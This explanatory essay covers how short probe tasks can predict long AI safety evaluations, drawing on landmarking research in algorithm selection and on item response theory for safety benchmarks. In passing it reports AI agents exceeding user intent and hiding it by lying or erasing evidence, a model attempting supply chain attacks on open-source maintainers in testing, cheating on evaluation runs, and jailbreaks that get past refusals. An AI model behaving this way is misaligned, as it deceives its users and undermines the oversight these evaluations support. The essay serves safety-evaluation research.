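# Landmarking for AI systems: predicting safety evaluations from short, cheap probe tasks

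## Predicting a long safety evaluation from a short one

Developers of large AI models test each new model for danger before they release it, checking, for example, whether it can break into a computer network, whether it deceives the people it works for, and whether it refuses to help with a crime. Thorough safety evaluations are slow. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, describes the steps in one that measures how long a software task an AI agent can handle. METR's staff set up the model, run it six times on every task, for about 1,000 runs altogether, and then check the results. The runs should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

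Suppose a developer has a few hours to decide whether staff may start using a new model and how tightly to guard it, but the full safety evaluation results are weeks away. Could a few short tasks, run the same afternoon, predict those results?

Early, provisional answers matter in practice. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company first judged that its model GPT-6 Astra might reach a "Critical" level of cyberattack ability, and concluded that it did after further evaluations. In the weeks before that announcement, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections.

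Machine learning has an old method for a similar problem. *Meta-Learning by Landmarking Various Learning Algorithms* (Pfahringer, Bensusan and Giraud-Carrier, 2000) proposed a way to predict which of several learning algorithms would do best on a new dataset without trying them all. The method runs a few simple, fast algorithms, called landmarkers, and uses their results to place the new dataset among known ones. The paper aimed to find rules of the form "where fast algorithm A beats fast algorithm B, slow algorithm X will beat slow algorithm Y". Landmarkers had to be much faster than the slow algorithms, since otherwise one might as well run those. They also had to differ from one another, because near-copies add little information and make it easier to fit a rule to coincidences.

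The original method uses learners as landmarks to describe an unknown dataset, while the AI safety version uses tasks as landmarks to describe an unknown model. A single table covers both versions, with invented numbers for the percentage of tasks solved.

| | Short tasks 1 | Short tasks 2 | Long evaluation | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model A | 35 | 20 | 5 | 40 |
| Small model B | 50 | 25 | 10 | 30 |
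| Large model C | 80 | 60 | 45 | ? |
| New model | 70 | 50 | ? | |

The last column of the table shows the original form of landmarking, in which someone has run the two fast models on the new dataset and wants to predict how the slow one will do. The bottom row shows the safety version, in which someone has run the new model on two short sets of tasks and wants to predict its result on the long evaluation. Both predictions rely on past results, which are the filled cells elsewhere in the table. The safety version has fewer of them because nobody can produce hundreds of frontier models the way Pfahringer and colleagues could generate hundreds of artificial datasets.

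The *probe* is the short, cheap set of tasks, and the *target evaluation* is the long or costly evaluation whose result it is used to predict. The *predictor* is the rule that turns probe results into a predicted target result. Researchers fit it on *calibration models*, for which they already have both probe and target results.

The term "landmarking" is still standard in algorithm selection but is rarely used elsewhere. Garouani (2025), in *An experimental survey and Perspective View on Meta-Learning for Automated Algorithms Selection*, lists it among the usual ways to characterise a dataset. Monteiro, Li and colleagues recently applied the idea to language models in *Landmark-Guided Policy Optimization for Multi-Objective Language Model Selection*, which cites the 2000 paper and describes "landmark fine-tuning". They train each candidate model on growing slices of a dataset and use the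 early results to decide which candidates to train further. This cut search time by about 74% on average compared with trying everything. The method selects a model to adapt for text classification and does not consider safety. No work on AI safety evaluation appears to use the term.

The idea is already in use under other names, such as "benchmark prediction" and "efficient evaluation". Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, come close to the original design. They run a new language model on a small set of reference questions, then feed its pattern of right and wrong answers into a classifier, trained on earlier models, that predicts whether the new model will answer some other question correctly. The classifier did about as well as one built from the new model's answers to the full set when the questions resembled the training questions. All the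 methods did worse on unfamiliar kinds of question, and none was clearly best.

### Targets and probes

Safety evaluations ask questions of different sorts, and a probe that works for one sort may be useless for another.

A *capability* evaluation measures what a model can do when it tries and is well equipped. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has models attack simulated company networks. An attack on one of these networks, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model gets 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The network has no active defenders, so success doesn't show that a model could attack a well-guarded company.

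A *propensity* evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has the choice, such as whether it deceives. METR's *June 2026 progress report* grades incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and by what it did to hide this, such as lying or erasing evidence. Such evaluations can be very large because the behaviour is uncommon. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags, or about one in 1,600 tasks. A probe of 100 of these tasks, picked at random, would most likely have produced no serious flags.

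A *safeguards* evaluation measures how well the protections around a model hold, for instance whether the model refuses harmful requests even when the user disguises them. For Astra, OpenAI repeated the jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a refusal) that had worked in earlier testing periods, and used automated attackers to search for new ones. The attacks that safeguards must withstand keep changing because people keep inventing jailbreaks.

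Probes differ too, mainly in how they relate to the target:

- A *subset probe* consists of items from the target evaluation itself, as when Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, estimate models' results on eight safety benchmarks from a small selection of the questions.
- A *proxy probe* consists of different, cheaper tasks, such as short hacking exercises used to predict success in a full network attack.
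- A *precursor test* measures an ability that people think a model must have before it can have a dangerous one, and its purpose is to give warning while the dangerous ability is still absent.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, gives a concrete example of a short probe and longer evaluations it might predict. The model solved 20 of 22 short "atomic" challenges at least once. Its average success rate was 59% on CyScenarioBench, which requires a whole attack from planning to completion, and it solved none of the hardest challenges in another suite built on real software and hardware. The atomic challenges are close to being too easy to separate the model from a stronger successor, because it has already solved nearly all of them.

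### What evaluations cost

The best public accounts of cost come from agent benchmarks, in which a model works through tasks with tools instead of answering single questions. Running nine models on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) covers most of those benchmarks and reports that the median cost of running one agent on one benchmark ranges from $22 for customer-service tasks to $276 for web browsing. Running one agent on all the benchmarks it covers costs about $800.

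Median costs understate what a frontier developer would pay, because its models are more expensive to run. A single run of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, has cost as much as $2,829. One run is also weak evidence, since an agent that succeeds on one attempt may fail on the next. Hugging Face estimates that running everything on the leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

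No developer or government institute appears to publish the price of a full safety evaluation, but the cost of one component can be roughly estimated. Ten runs of "The Last Ones", a test on a simulated network, use a billion tokens at the maximum length. Hugging Face quotes input prices from $0.10 per million tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash to $15 for Claude Opus 4.1, both older models, so the billion tokens would cost between $100 and $15,000. This estimate ignores discounts for repeated text, the higher price of output, and staff time. A full evaluation would also include many other tests.

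Giving the model fewer tokens per task reduces the compute a probe needs, but it also changes the measurement. AISI reports that modest compute limits understate what models can do on cyber tasks, so a probe with a small token budget may measure something different from the full evaluation.

The evaluations that a probe must predict are getting longer. Most of the tasks behind METR's original measurements took people eight hours or less, as its *February 2026 progress report* acknowledged, and by June METR was describing agents that complete some tasks that would take people weeks. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. These changes make a good probe more valuable. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* also points out that a developer can repeat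 a short evaluation on many of the intermediate versions of a model saved during training, when it would run the full one only a few times.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a compulsory testing period before a company may use a new model internally, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. It argues in part that more capable models have problems that are harder to elicit in a short time, such as those involving memory or large groups of agents. If so, a short probe could help testers decide how to spend the waiting period but could not replace it.

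### How good is a prediction?

Researchers commonly report one or more of three measures, and these can disagree badly.

*Rank correlation* (Spearman's rho) measures how closely the order of the models by predicted score matches their order by actual score. It ranges from −1, when one order is the exact reverse of the other, to 1, when the two are identical. With *n* models and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks.

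*Mean absolute error* is the average distance between predicted and actual scores, in points.

*R²* compares the predictor with guessing the average score for every model. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of the predictor's squared errors to the sum of the squared differences between the actual scores and their average. Perfect prediction gives 1, doing no better than guessing the average gives 0, and doing worse gives a negative number.

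Take five models and a target evaluation scored from 0 to 100, on which a higher score means a more dangerous ability.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Rank correlation | R² | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | | | |
| Predictor 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 20 |
| Predictor 2 | 26 | 24 | 46 | 44 | 60 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 4.8 |

Predictor 1 gets the order exactly right but every score wrong by 20 points. It is ideal for choosing the best of the five models. Suppose, though, that the developer decides any model scoring above 45 needs extra protection. D and E both score above 45, but Predictor 1 puts them below it. Each is a *miss*, a dangerous result that the probe did not signal. Predictor 2 does much better on the two measures of score and catches E, but it still misses D by a point and gives a *false alarm* on C, a signal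 with no dangerous result behind it. Whether a miss or a false alarm does more harm depends on what the developer does next, which none of the three measures takes into account.

A predictor can also have a small average error and still be useless. Suppose five models refuse 95, 96, 97, 98 and 99% of harmful requests, and a predictor gives 97, 98, 99, 95 and 96. The mean absolute error is only 2.4 points, but the rank correlation is −0.5 and R² is −2. Guessing the average, 97, for every model would have halved the error without any probe. Such narrow ranges are fairly common in safety work, because most models from careful developers pass most of the tests. This is a reason to ask for R² or a comparison with the plain average whenever someone quotes a low error.

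These figures are meaningful only if they come from models that were not used to fit the predictor. Suppose the probe has five tasks, the predictor gives each task a weight, and there are five calibration models. Five adjustable weights can nearly always match five scores exactly, even if the probe results are random numbers that are useless for predicting the next model's score.

The remedy is *held-out testing*. Researchers set one model aside, fit the predictor on the rest, and compare its prediction for the missing model with the real score. They repeat this for each model in turn. If they also chose the probe's tasks by looking at past results, they have to choose them again each time without the held-out model's results. Otherwise, the predictor depends on information about the model it is being tested on.

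The results depend a good deal on which models researchers hold out. Ndzomga tried several arrangements, including one that held out every agent built on a given scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and retries). With the best way of choosing tasks for each benchmark, the average rank correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 across the arrangements, while R² ranged from 0.90 down to 0.54. So a probe that ranks agents reliably may still predict poorly whether one of them has crossed a fixed threshold.

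Developers usually need to predict safety evaluation results for a new model that is stronger than any in the calibration set. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks and found that all of them relied on the new model's resemblance to the old ones. Accuracy fell markedly when the new model was stronger, and the paper concludes that prediction fails at the frontier, where people need it most. Error measured on randomly held-out models is therefore weak evidence of how well a predictor will work on the next frontier model. A fairer test would fit the predictor on older, weaker models and try it on the newest.

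## Where landmarking came from: choosing a learning algorithm

Landmarking began as a way to choose a learning algorithm for classification, the task of sorting examples into classes, such as loan applicants into good and bad risks. A learning algorithm, or *learner*, takes a dataset of examples that people have already classified and produces a rule for classifying new ones. No learner is best on every dataset, so the reliable way to choose is to test every candidate with *cross-validation*, which usually holds out each tenth of the data in turn for testing. This takes too long for slow learners and large datasets.

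Most earlier shortcuts relied on statistical descriptions of the dataset, such as the number of attributes (the facts recorded about each example) or how much information they carry about the class. Pfahringer and colleagues wanted a more direct approach, so they tested how well simple learners do on the dataset. If a learner that can only draw straight boundaries does well, straight boundaries probably separate the classes. Bensusan and Giraud-Carrier (2000), in *Harmonia loosely praestabilita*, picture the method as a map on which each learner has a region of datasets that suit it. If a new dataset suits fast learners 1 and 3 but not 2, that narrows down where it lies on the map. Past datasets from the same area then show which slow learner tends to do well there.

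Pfahringer and colleagues proposed that a landmarker's running time should grow no faster than *n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of examples. They set this limit with StatLog in mind, an earlier European project in which some statistical tests took time proportional to *n*³. For 10,000 examples, *n* log *n* is about 130,000 and *n*³ is a trillion. They also wanted landmarkers to differ in *bias*, a learner's built-in preference for certain kinds of rule. A linear discriminant separates classes with straight boundaries, for instance, while a decision tree splits the examples on one attribute at a time.

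### Success on artificial data

To fit a predictor, the researchers needed many datasets for which they knew which learning algorithm performed best, so they generated them. Each dataset came from a random list of if-then rules. They varied the numbers of examples, classes, numeric attributes and irrelevant attributes, as well as the amount of noise, and generated one dataset for each combination, 216 in total.

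They used three landmarkers: a linear discriminant, naive Bayes (which treats the attributes as independent pieces of evidence) and C5.0 (which grows a decision tree). They also recorded five simple facts about each dataset, such as the number of classes. The candidate algorithms were Ripper, which learns a list of if-then rules; Ltree, a tree learner that also uses linear discriminants; and boosted C5.0, which grows a series of trees, each concentrating on the examples that earlier trees got wrong, and combines their votes. A fourth candidate, nearest neighbour, lost on all 216 datasets, and they suspect a bug.

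For each pair of candidates, the researchers trained another learning algorithm, the *meta-learner*, to predict which one would win. They tried eight meta-learners, and Ripper was the best in this role too. The table gives the percentage of wrong predictions under cross-validation.

| Pair of candidates | Always guessing the more frequent winner | Predictor fitted by Ripper |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted C5.0 or Ripper | 50.0 | 20.8 |
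| Ltree or Ripper | 19.4 | 15.3 |
| Ltree or boosted C5.0 | 19.9 | 13.9 |

The gain is large for the first pair and modest for the others. Choosing the best meta-learner after seeing the results also makes the method look better than it is. On Ltree against Ripper, three of the eight meta-learners did worse than guessing.

Ripper's predictors are short enough to read. One rule, for choosing between boosted C5.0 and Ripper, is `c5.0boost :- c5<=0.09 (72/26)`. It selects boosted C5.0 when a single C5.0 tree has an error rate of 9% or less, and it was right on 72 datasets and wrong on 26. The rule makes sense because boosting combines C5.0 trees, and where one tree does well, a group of them probably will too. But it compares a landmarker with a fixed threshold. The paper's aim was to find rules that compare two landmarkers with each other, and none of the rules printed from this experiment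 does so.

Another experiment used 222 artificial datasets with true-or-false attributes and 18 real ones from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine. Its four landmarkers were even simpler. Three classified examples by a single attribute (the most informative, the least informative, or one picked at random), and the fourth applied nearest neighbour to only the most informative attributes. The meta-learners had to predict whether a given learner, or family of learners, would clearly beat the average of ten standard ones. For decision trees, the best meta-learner was wrong 34.6% of the time, compared with 47% for always predicting the more common answer.

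The researchers then fitted predictors on the 222 artificial datasets alone and tested them on the 18 real ones. This was the paper's only test of whether predictors fitted on artificial data work on real data. They measured how much accuracy was lost through wrong choices. For decision trees, the average loss was 2.1 percentage points, compared with 9.6 if every choice had been wrong. The researchers considered these results to show a considerable level of accuracy. But each choice had only two options, so choosing at random would lose about half the maximum. Landmarking did much better than that for decision trees and naive Bayes, slightly worse for nearest neighbour (a loss of 3.6 points out of a possible 6.7), and clearly worse for boosted C5.0 (4.4 out of 6.5).

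The last experiment compared landmarks with six of the older statistical descriptions, on 320 more artificial datasets. The predictor had to name the best of ten learners, or answer "tie" if the best and worst were within 10% of each other. With a C5.0 tree as meta-learner, predictions were wrong 24.2% of the time using landmarks and 34.2% using the statistical descriptions. Always answering "tie" was wrong 46% of the time. Landmarks did better with eight of the ten meta-learners. When the C5.0 tree used both kinds of information, its error rate was 31.4%, worse than with landmarks alone, probably because the extra columns contained more chance patterns to fit.

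### Failure on real data

A year later Fürnkranz and Petrak (2001), in *An Evaluation of Landmarking Variants*, tried the method on 48 real datasets, each with at least 1,000 examples. Their candidates were Ripper, Ltree and three versions of C5.0 (a tree, a set of rules, and boosted trees), which make ten pairs. To limit computation, they used naive Bayes, a linear discriminant, and the best, worst and average single-attribute classifiers as landmarkers, and scored them all on their training data instead of cross-validating. They tested each predictor by holding out one dataset at a time.

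Always guessing the more frequent winner was wrong 30.6% of the time, averaged over the ten pairs. Predictors that used the landmarkers' accuracies did worse and were wrong about 34% of the time.

Fürnkranz and Petrak had expected trouble from raw accuracies, and they illustrate why with four invented datasets.

| | Landmarker 1 | Landmarker 2 | Better algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | A |
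| Dataset 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | B |
| Dataset 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | A |
| Dataset 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | B |

A predictor limited to one cutoff on one landmarker can get at most three of the four datasets right. For example, "choose A if landmarker 1 scores above 0.85" is right on datasets 1, 2 and 4 but wrong on dataset 3. A predictor with several cutoffs could fit all four, but only by memorising them, and it would have no good basis for choosing an algorithm on a new dataset where the landmarkers score 0.5 and 0.4. The rule "choose A if landmarker 1 scores higher than landmarker 2" gets all four right and picks A for the new dataset. Raw accuracy depends mostly on how hard the dataset is, and in this example difficulty is unrelated to which algorithm wins.

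*Relative landmarks* therefore record how the landmarkers compare with one another on the same dataset. Fürnkranz and Petrak tried four ways of recording this, with two meta-learners, Ripper and C4.5 (the predecessor of C5.0). The table shows the average percentage of wrong predictions.

| Information given to the meta-learner | Ripper | C4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (guess the more frequent winner) | 30.6 | 30.6 |
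| Accuracy of each landmarker (absolute) | 34.0 | 33.7 |
| Which of each pair did better | 29.2 | 31.8 |
| Which landmarker came first, second and so on | 33.2 | 29.3 |
| Rank of each landmarker | 38.0 | 37.4 |
| Ratio of accuracies for each pair | 34.3 | 34.8 |

Only two of the eight results for relative landmarks beat guessing, and neither by much. Those two results are averages that depend heavily on one question, whether to boost a C5.0 tree. Always giving the more common answer was wrong on 10 of the 48 datasets, and predictors using absolute landmarks were wrong on 17. When the meta-learners had the landmarkers' ranks, they learned one rule, which was wrong on only 2. The rule chooses a plain tree if the best single-attribute classifier beats every other landmarker, and a boosted tree otherwise.

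Fürnkranz and Petrak suggest that such a win is a sign of one strongly informative attribute among many irrelevant ones. Boosting could then do harm by pushing later trees towards the less relevant attributes. Their explanation is plausible, but they ran 1,860 evaluations, counting every combination of candidates, meta-learners and types of landmark. With that many, one or two results may look striking by luck. They planned to investigate the rule further.

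Their other new idea was the *subsampling landmark*, which comes from running the candidates themselves on a small part of the data instead of running a simple learner on all of it. They trained each candidate on 100 examples and on 200, and tested the result on a tenth of the full dataset. The simplest way to use these results is to pick the candidate that did better on the sample. With 100 examples, this made more mistakes than always picking the candidate that won more often on eight of the ten pairs. Doubling the sample improved the choice on five pairs and worsened it on the other five, even though more data should have helped.

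That pattern suggests noise, which is Fürnkranz and Petrak's explanation. On the smallest datasets, a tenth of the data is only about 100 test examples. A learner with a true accuracy of 80% would typically score between 72% and 88% on a test of that size, and the choice of training examples would add further variation. Their candidates performed very similarly, so this much variation could easily hide the differences between them. Fürnkranz and Petrak recommended using larger samples or averaging over several samples of the same size.

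### Why the results differed

Fürnkranz and Petrak offer several explanations for why their 2001 results were so much worse than those of the 2000 paper. The earlier study had 216 artificial datasets to learn from, while theirs had 48 real ones. It also used landmarkers that took more computation, including a cross-validated C5.0 tree. In its experiments with real data, it compared learners from different families, whereas the five learners in the 2001 study were closely related.

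The amount of computation the landmarkers need can't explain all the results. It probably matters for the rule quoted above, which uses the error of a C5.0 tree to predict the success of boosted C5.0 trees. But the 2000 experiment with 240 datasets mostly used single-attribute landmarkers, which needed as little computation as those of 2001, and its predictions still beat guessing.

The similarity of the candidates is also only a partial explanation, since the 216-dataset experiment succeeded with three of the candidates that Fürnkranz and Petrak used. But similarity does make a count of wrong choices misleading, because choosing the worse of two learners that differ by a tenth of a point counts as a full mistake even though the user loses almost nothing.

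The data seem the most likely cause. All 216 artificial datasets came from one generator, so each held-out dataset closely resembled some of the others, while a new real dataset may resemble none of them. The weak results on the 18 real datasets in the 2000 paper fit this explanation. *Meta-QSAR* (2017), which applies algorithm selection to drug discovery, gives it some support too. It cites a study by Amasyali and Ersoy that found correlations between dataset measures and learners' performance were typically above 0.9 on artificial and standard benchmark data, but below 0.8 on drug-discovery data. Many benchmark datasets are real, though, so the important difference may be between familiar and unfamiliar data rather than between artificial and real data. The 2000 and 2001 papers changed too many things at once to establish the cause.

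*Estimating the Predictive Accuracy of a Classifier* (Bensusan and Kalousis, 2001) found that landmarks can predict learners' accuracy well and still rank the learners poorly. The study used landmarks from 65 datasets to predict the accuracy of eight learners. The predictions were off by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, against 13 to 15 for guessing each learner's mean, and were far better than predictions from statistical descriptions. But ranking the learners by predicted accuracy for each dataset gave an average rank correlation of only 0.18 with the true order. Using the same fixed order for every dataset gave 0.33, and statistical descriptions gave 0.44 with the same regression method.

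Landmarks can predict each learner's error well and still fail to identify the best learner, because they measure how hard a dataset is, and difficulty affects all learners together. Suppose a predictor estimates one learner's error as 0.8 times the error of naive Bayes and another's as 0.9 times. Both estimates may be close to the truth on every dataset, but the predictor will always rank the first learner ahead, even on datasets where the second has the lower error.

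The same thing could happen with AI models, because a strong model tends to do well on most tests. A probe might accurately predict a model's general level without identifying the tasks on which the model is better or worse than that. This would be a serious gap if, for example, a model of average overall ability was unusually good at breaking into networks.

### From separate landmarkers to partial runs

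Leite and Brazdil (2005), in *Predicting Relative Performance of Classifiers from Samples*, noted that researchers had made little use of landmarking after its promising start. They went back to subsampling and added *learning curves*, which show how a learner's accuracy changes with more data. Their method runs two candidate algorithms on one or more small samples of the new dataset, finds the three past datasets whose curves began most similarly, and checks which candidate did better on those datasets with all the data.

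Leite and Brazdil tested the method on 30 datasets, choosing between two very different learning algorithms, C5.0 and a support vector machine. Using a single sample size of 91 examples, they picked the winner on 23 datasets. Choosing from statistical descriptions was right on 20, and always choosing the more common winner was right on 16. A lead of three datasets over the descriptions is weak evidence. Still, it is interesting that samples smaller than Fürnkranz and Petrak's could work at all. Leite and Brazdil's candidates were less alike, and they averaged ten curves per dataset to reduce noise, which gave much better results than using one.

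At first, adding larger samples made the predictions worse. Leite and Brazdil attributed this to the retrieved curves, which can have the right shape but sit too high or too low, so they rescaled them. Suppose a candidate scores 60% and 65% on the first two samples of a new dataset, and the most similar past curve begins at 66% and 71.5% and ends at 88%. Multiplying the past curve by 0.91 makes the beginnings match and lowers the predicted final accuracy to 80%. With this correction and seven sample sizes, the method was right 86.6% of the time and ran 5.4 times faster than cross-validation. With fewer than about five sample sizes, the correction made the predictions worse, and with 11 or 12, the method took as long as cross-validation.

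Van Rijn (2016), in *Massively collaborative machine learning*, ran a much larger test, with 30 learners on 105 datasets. It included the crude method that had failed in 2001, running every candidate on a small sample and picking the best. With samples of 256 examples, this method found the best learner, or one statistically indistinguishable from it, more than 75% of the time. Counting statistical ties as correct raises that figure considerably, because choosing a learner about as good as the best isn't scored as an error. The method matched or beat the more elaborate learning-curve methods in most settings, and van Rijn concludes that researchers had mistakenly neglected it. The main risk is that learning curves cross, so the best learner on a small sample may not be the best on the full dataset. Van Rijn found that this happens less often as samples grow.

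Later work also used relative landmarks. Leite, Brazdil and Vanschoren (2012), in *Selecting Classification Algorithms with Active Testing on Similar Datasets*, used them to run a tournament among 292 versions of various algorithms. Each round compares the current best algorithm with the one that most clearly outperformed it on similar past datasets. These are full runs, but the method needs fewer of them. *A meta-learning recommender system for hyperparameter tuning* (2019) aimed only to predict when adjusting the settings of a support vector machine would be worth the effort. Relative landmarks combined with simple facts about the dataset did significantly better than the usual dataset descriptions with most of the meta-learners tried.

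Later work has moved away from separate landmarkers. Mohan, Ruhkopf and Lindauer (2022), in *Towards Meta-learned Algorithm Selection using Implicit Fidelity Information*, argue that a simple learner is informative only insofar as it fits data similarly to the candidates, which is hard to know in advance. They instead use partial runs of the candidates, on part of the data or for part of the training time. On seven collections of results, the rank correlation between predicted and final order was between 0.39 and 0.62 after the first tenth of the sequence of partial runs, and between 0.55 and 0.77 after half. They describe this approach as exchanging a problem of alignment for one of precision, because a partial run measures the right learner but may measure it too roughly.

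AI evaluators face much the same trade-off. A proxy probe, like a separate landmarker, can take very little compute but may measure the wrong thing. A subset probe is closer to a partial run because its tasks come from the target evaluation, and its main risk is having too few of them.

### Conditions for a useful probe

Carried over to AI models, these results suggest that a probe is likely to work when:

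- It costs far less than the target evaluation, including every repeat needed to get a stable result.
- Its tasks measure different things. Ten near-identical coding puzzles may be little better than one.
- It measures something that the target result depends on. Bensusan and Giraud-Carrier changed their landmarkers with the pool of candidates, and a probe that works for one target evaluation likewise needs a fresh test before anyone relies on it for another.
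- Chance variation in its results is smaller than the differences between models that the predictor has to detect.
- The calibration models are numerous compared with the probe results fed into the predictor, and the new model resembles them.
- Target results differ enough between models for a wrong prediction to matter.
- The predictor uses the probe results in a form that suits the question. Raw scores suit a question about a model's general level, while comparisons between tasks may suit a question about its particular strengths.
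- On models held out from the fitting, the predictor beats both a constant guess and the simplest use of the probe, which is to assume that the model with the best probe result will also have the best target result.

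## Probes taken from the target evaluation itself

The easiest way to shorten an evaluation is to run only part of it. If the target has 5,000 questions, a developer can draw 100 at random and report the percentage the model passes. For a model that would pass 80% of the full set, the estimate will be off by about 3 points on average. Random sampling needs no data on earlier models. Most research on subset probes is about whether carefully chosen questions can estimate the full score more accurately than the same number of random ones.

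By 2024, researchers could estimate scores on ability tests fairly well from a small subset of the questions. A method called Anchor Points grouped questions that earlier models had handled similarly and kept one from each group. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) built on this idea. It used 100 questions to estimate models' accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark of about 14,000 questions, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. Choosing the 100 questions at random would give an error of 3 or 4 points. The paper's best method used item response theory, which researchers have since applied to safety benchmarks.

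### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it allows examiners to compare people who answered different questions. The version most common in AI research describes each item with two numbers and each model with one:

- θ (theta) is the model's level on whatever the test measures.
- *b* is the item's difficulty.
- *a* is the item's discrimination, which says how sharply it separates models above its difficulty from models below it.

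The probability that the model passes the item is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 when θ equals *b* and approaches 1 as θ rises above *b*. On a safety benchmark, "passing" usually means responding safely, so a difficult item is one that even fairly safe models fail.

Researchers first run the calibration models on the whole benchmark and fit *a*, *b* and θ to the passes and failures. They then hold *a* and *b* fixed and estimate a new model's θ from the few items it has attempted.

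Some items help with that estimate much more than others. The *Fisher information* of an item, a²P(1 − P), measures how much one response narrows down θ. For a given *a*, it is highest when the model has an even chance of passing, where it equals a²/4. Here are three items for a model at θ = 0:

| Discrimination (*a*) | Difficulty (*b*) | Chance of passing | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
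| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of θ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. So one response to the item in the top row gives as much information as 16 responses to items like the one in the middle row, or about 100 to items like the one in the bottom row. The bottom item would be more useful for a model at θ = 3, where it would carry information of 1.0.

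### Adaptive testing

Since the best items depend on the model's level, which nobody knows at the start, *adaptive testing* estimates the level and chooses the items together:

1. Start with a guess, usually θ = 0.
2. Pick the unused item with the most information at the current estimate.
3. Run the model on it and update the estimate.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out or the standard error is small enough.

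Suppose the first item has *a* = 2 and *b* = 0. Under the usual starting assumption that levels have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a pass raises the estimate to about 0.52 and a failure lowers it to about −0.52. The next item will probably have a difficulty near the new estimate.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applied this loop to language models during training. They fitted the item parameters on 102 models and tested the method on saved versions of six others. One test used 10 items from one benchmark to predict a model's rank on another benchmark of the same ability. When the items were random and scored by percentage correct, the predictions missed by 20.0 places on average. Scoring random items by θ cut this to 14.1, and choosing the items adaptively cut it to 10.1. More than half of the improvement therefore came from scoring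 by θ, which takes account of which items the model passed.

Adaptive testing can also stop once the estimate is precise enough. For one model and benchmark, this took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway, so a fixed number would have been wasteful at some stages and too small at others.

### Six safety benchmarks

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tried the same method on six safety benchmarks. AIR-Bench 2024, Anthropic Red Team, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist of prompts that invite a harmful response. SafetyBench has multiple-choice questions about safety. WMDP-Bio is really a capability test, because it tests biology knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and correct answers count as unsafe.

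For each benchmark, they set aside 10 models at random, fitted the item parameters on the rest, and checked how well a small number of items reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of those 10. They repeated this with 70 to 100 random splits. The table gives the average rank correlations at the smallest number of items they tried for which adaptive testing reached 0.90. Adaptive testing never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so that row uses the largest number they tried.

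| Benchmark | Models | Items in full | Items used | Adaptive | Random | Spread of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
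| WMDP-Bio | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

With six of AIR-Bench's 5,694 prompts, adaptive testing ranked 10 models with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for random selection. At 0.91, a model is typically about one place from its true rank, and at 0.73 about two places. With 38 prompts, random selection reached 0.93 and adaptive testing 0.94. Random selection is therefore enough to rank these models with less than 1% of AIR-Bench, and adaptive testing, which relies on item response theory, saves a few dozen more prompts.

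Spagliardi and colleagues explain the differences between benchmarks mainly by the spread of discrimination, shown in the last column. This is the standard deviation of the items' *a* values divided by their average. The higher it is, the more concentrated the information is in a few items, and the more a method that finds those items should beat random choice. AIR-Bench fits this explanation well. It has a few very discriminating items, which adaptive testing uses up early and larger random samples begin to include by chance. HarmBench has a more moderate spread, so selecting items helps less.

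The paper acknowledges that this explanation is incomplete. Adaptive testing did much better than random choice on SimpleSafetyTests, which has the lowest spread, but worse on SafetyBench, which has one of the highest. With 19 SafetyBench items, methods based on item response theory reached about 0.71, against 0.46 for random choice. Random choice had caught up by 68 items, and it reached 0.90 with about 556.

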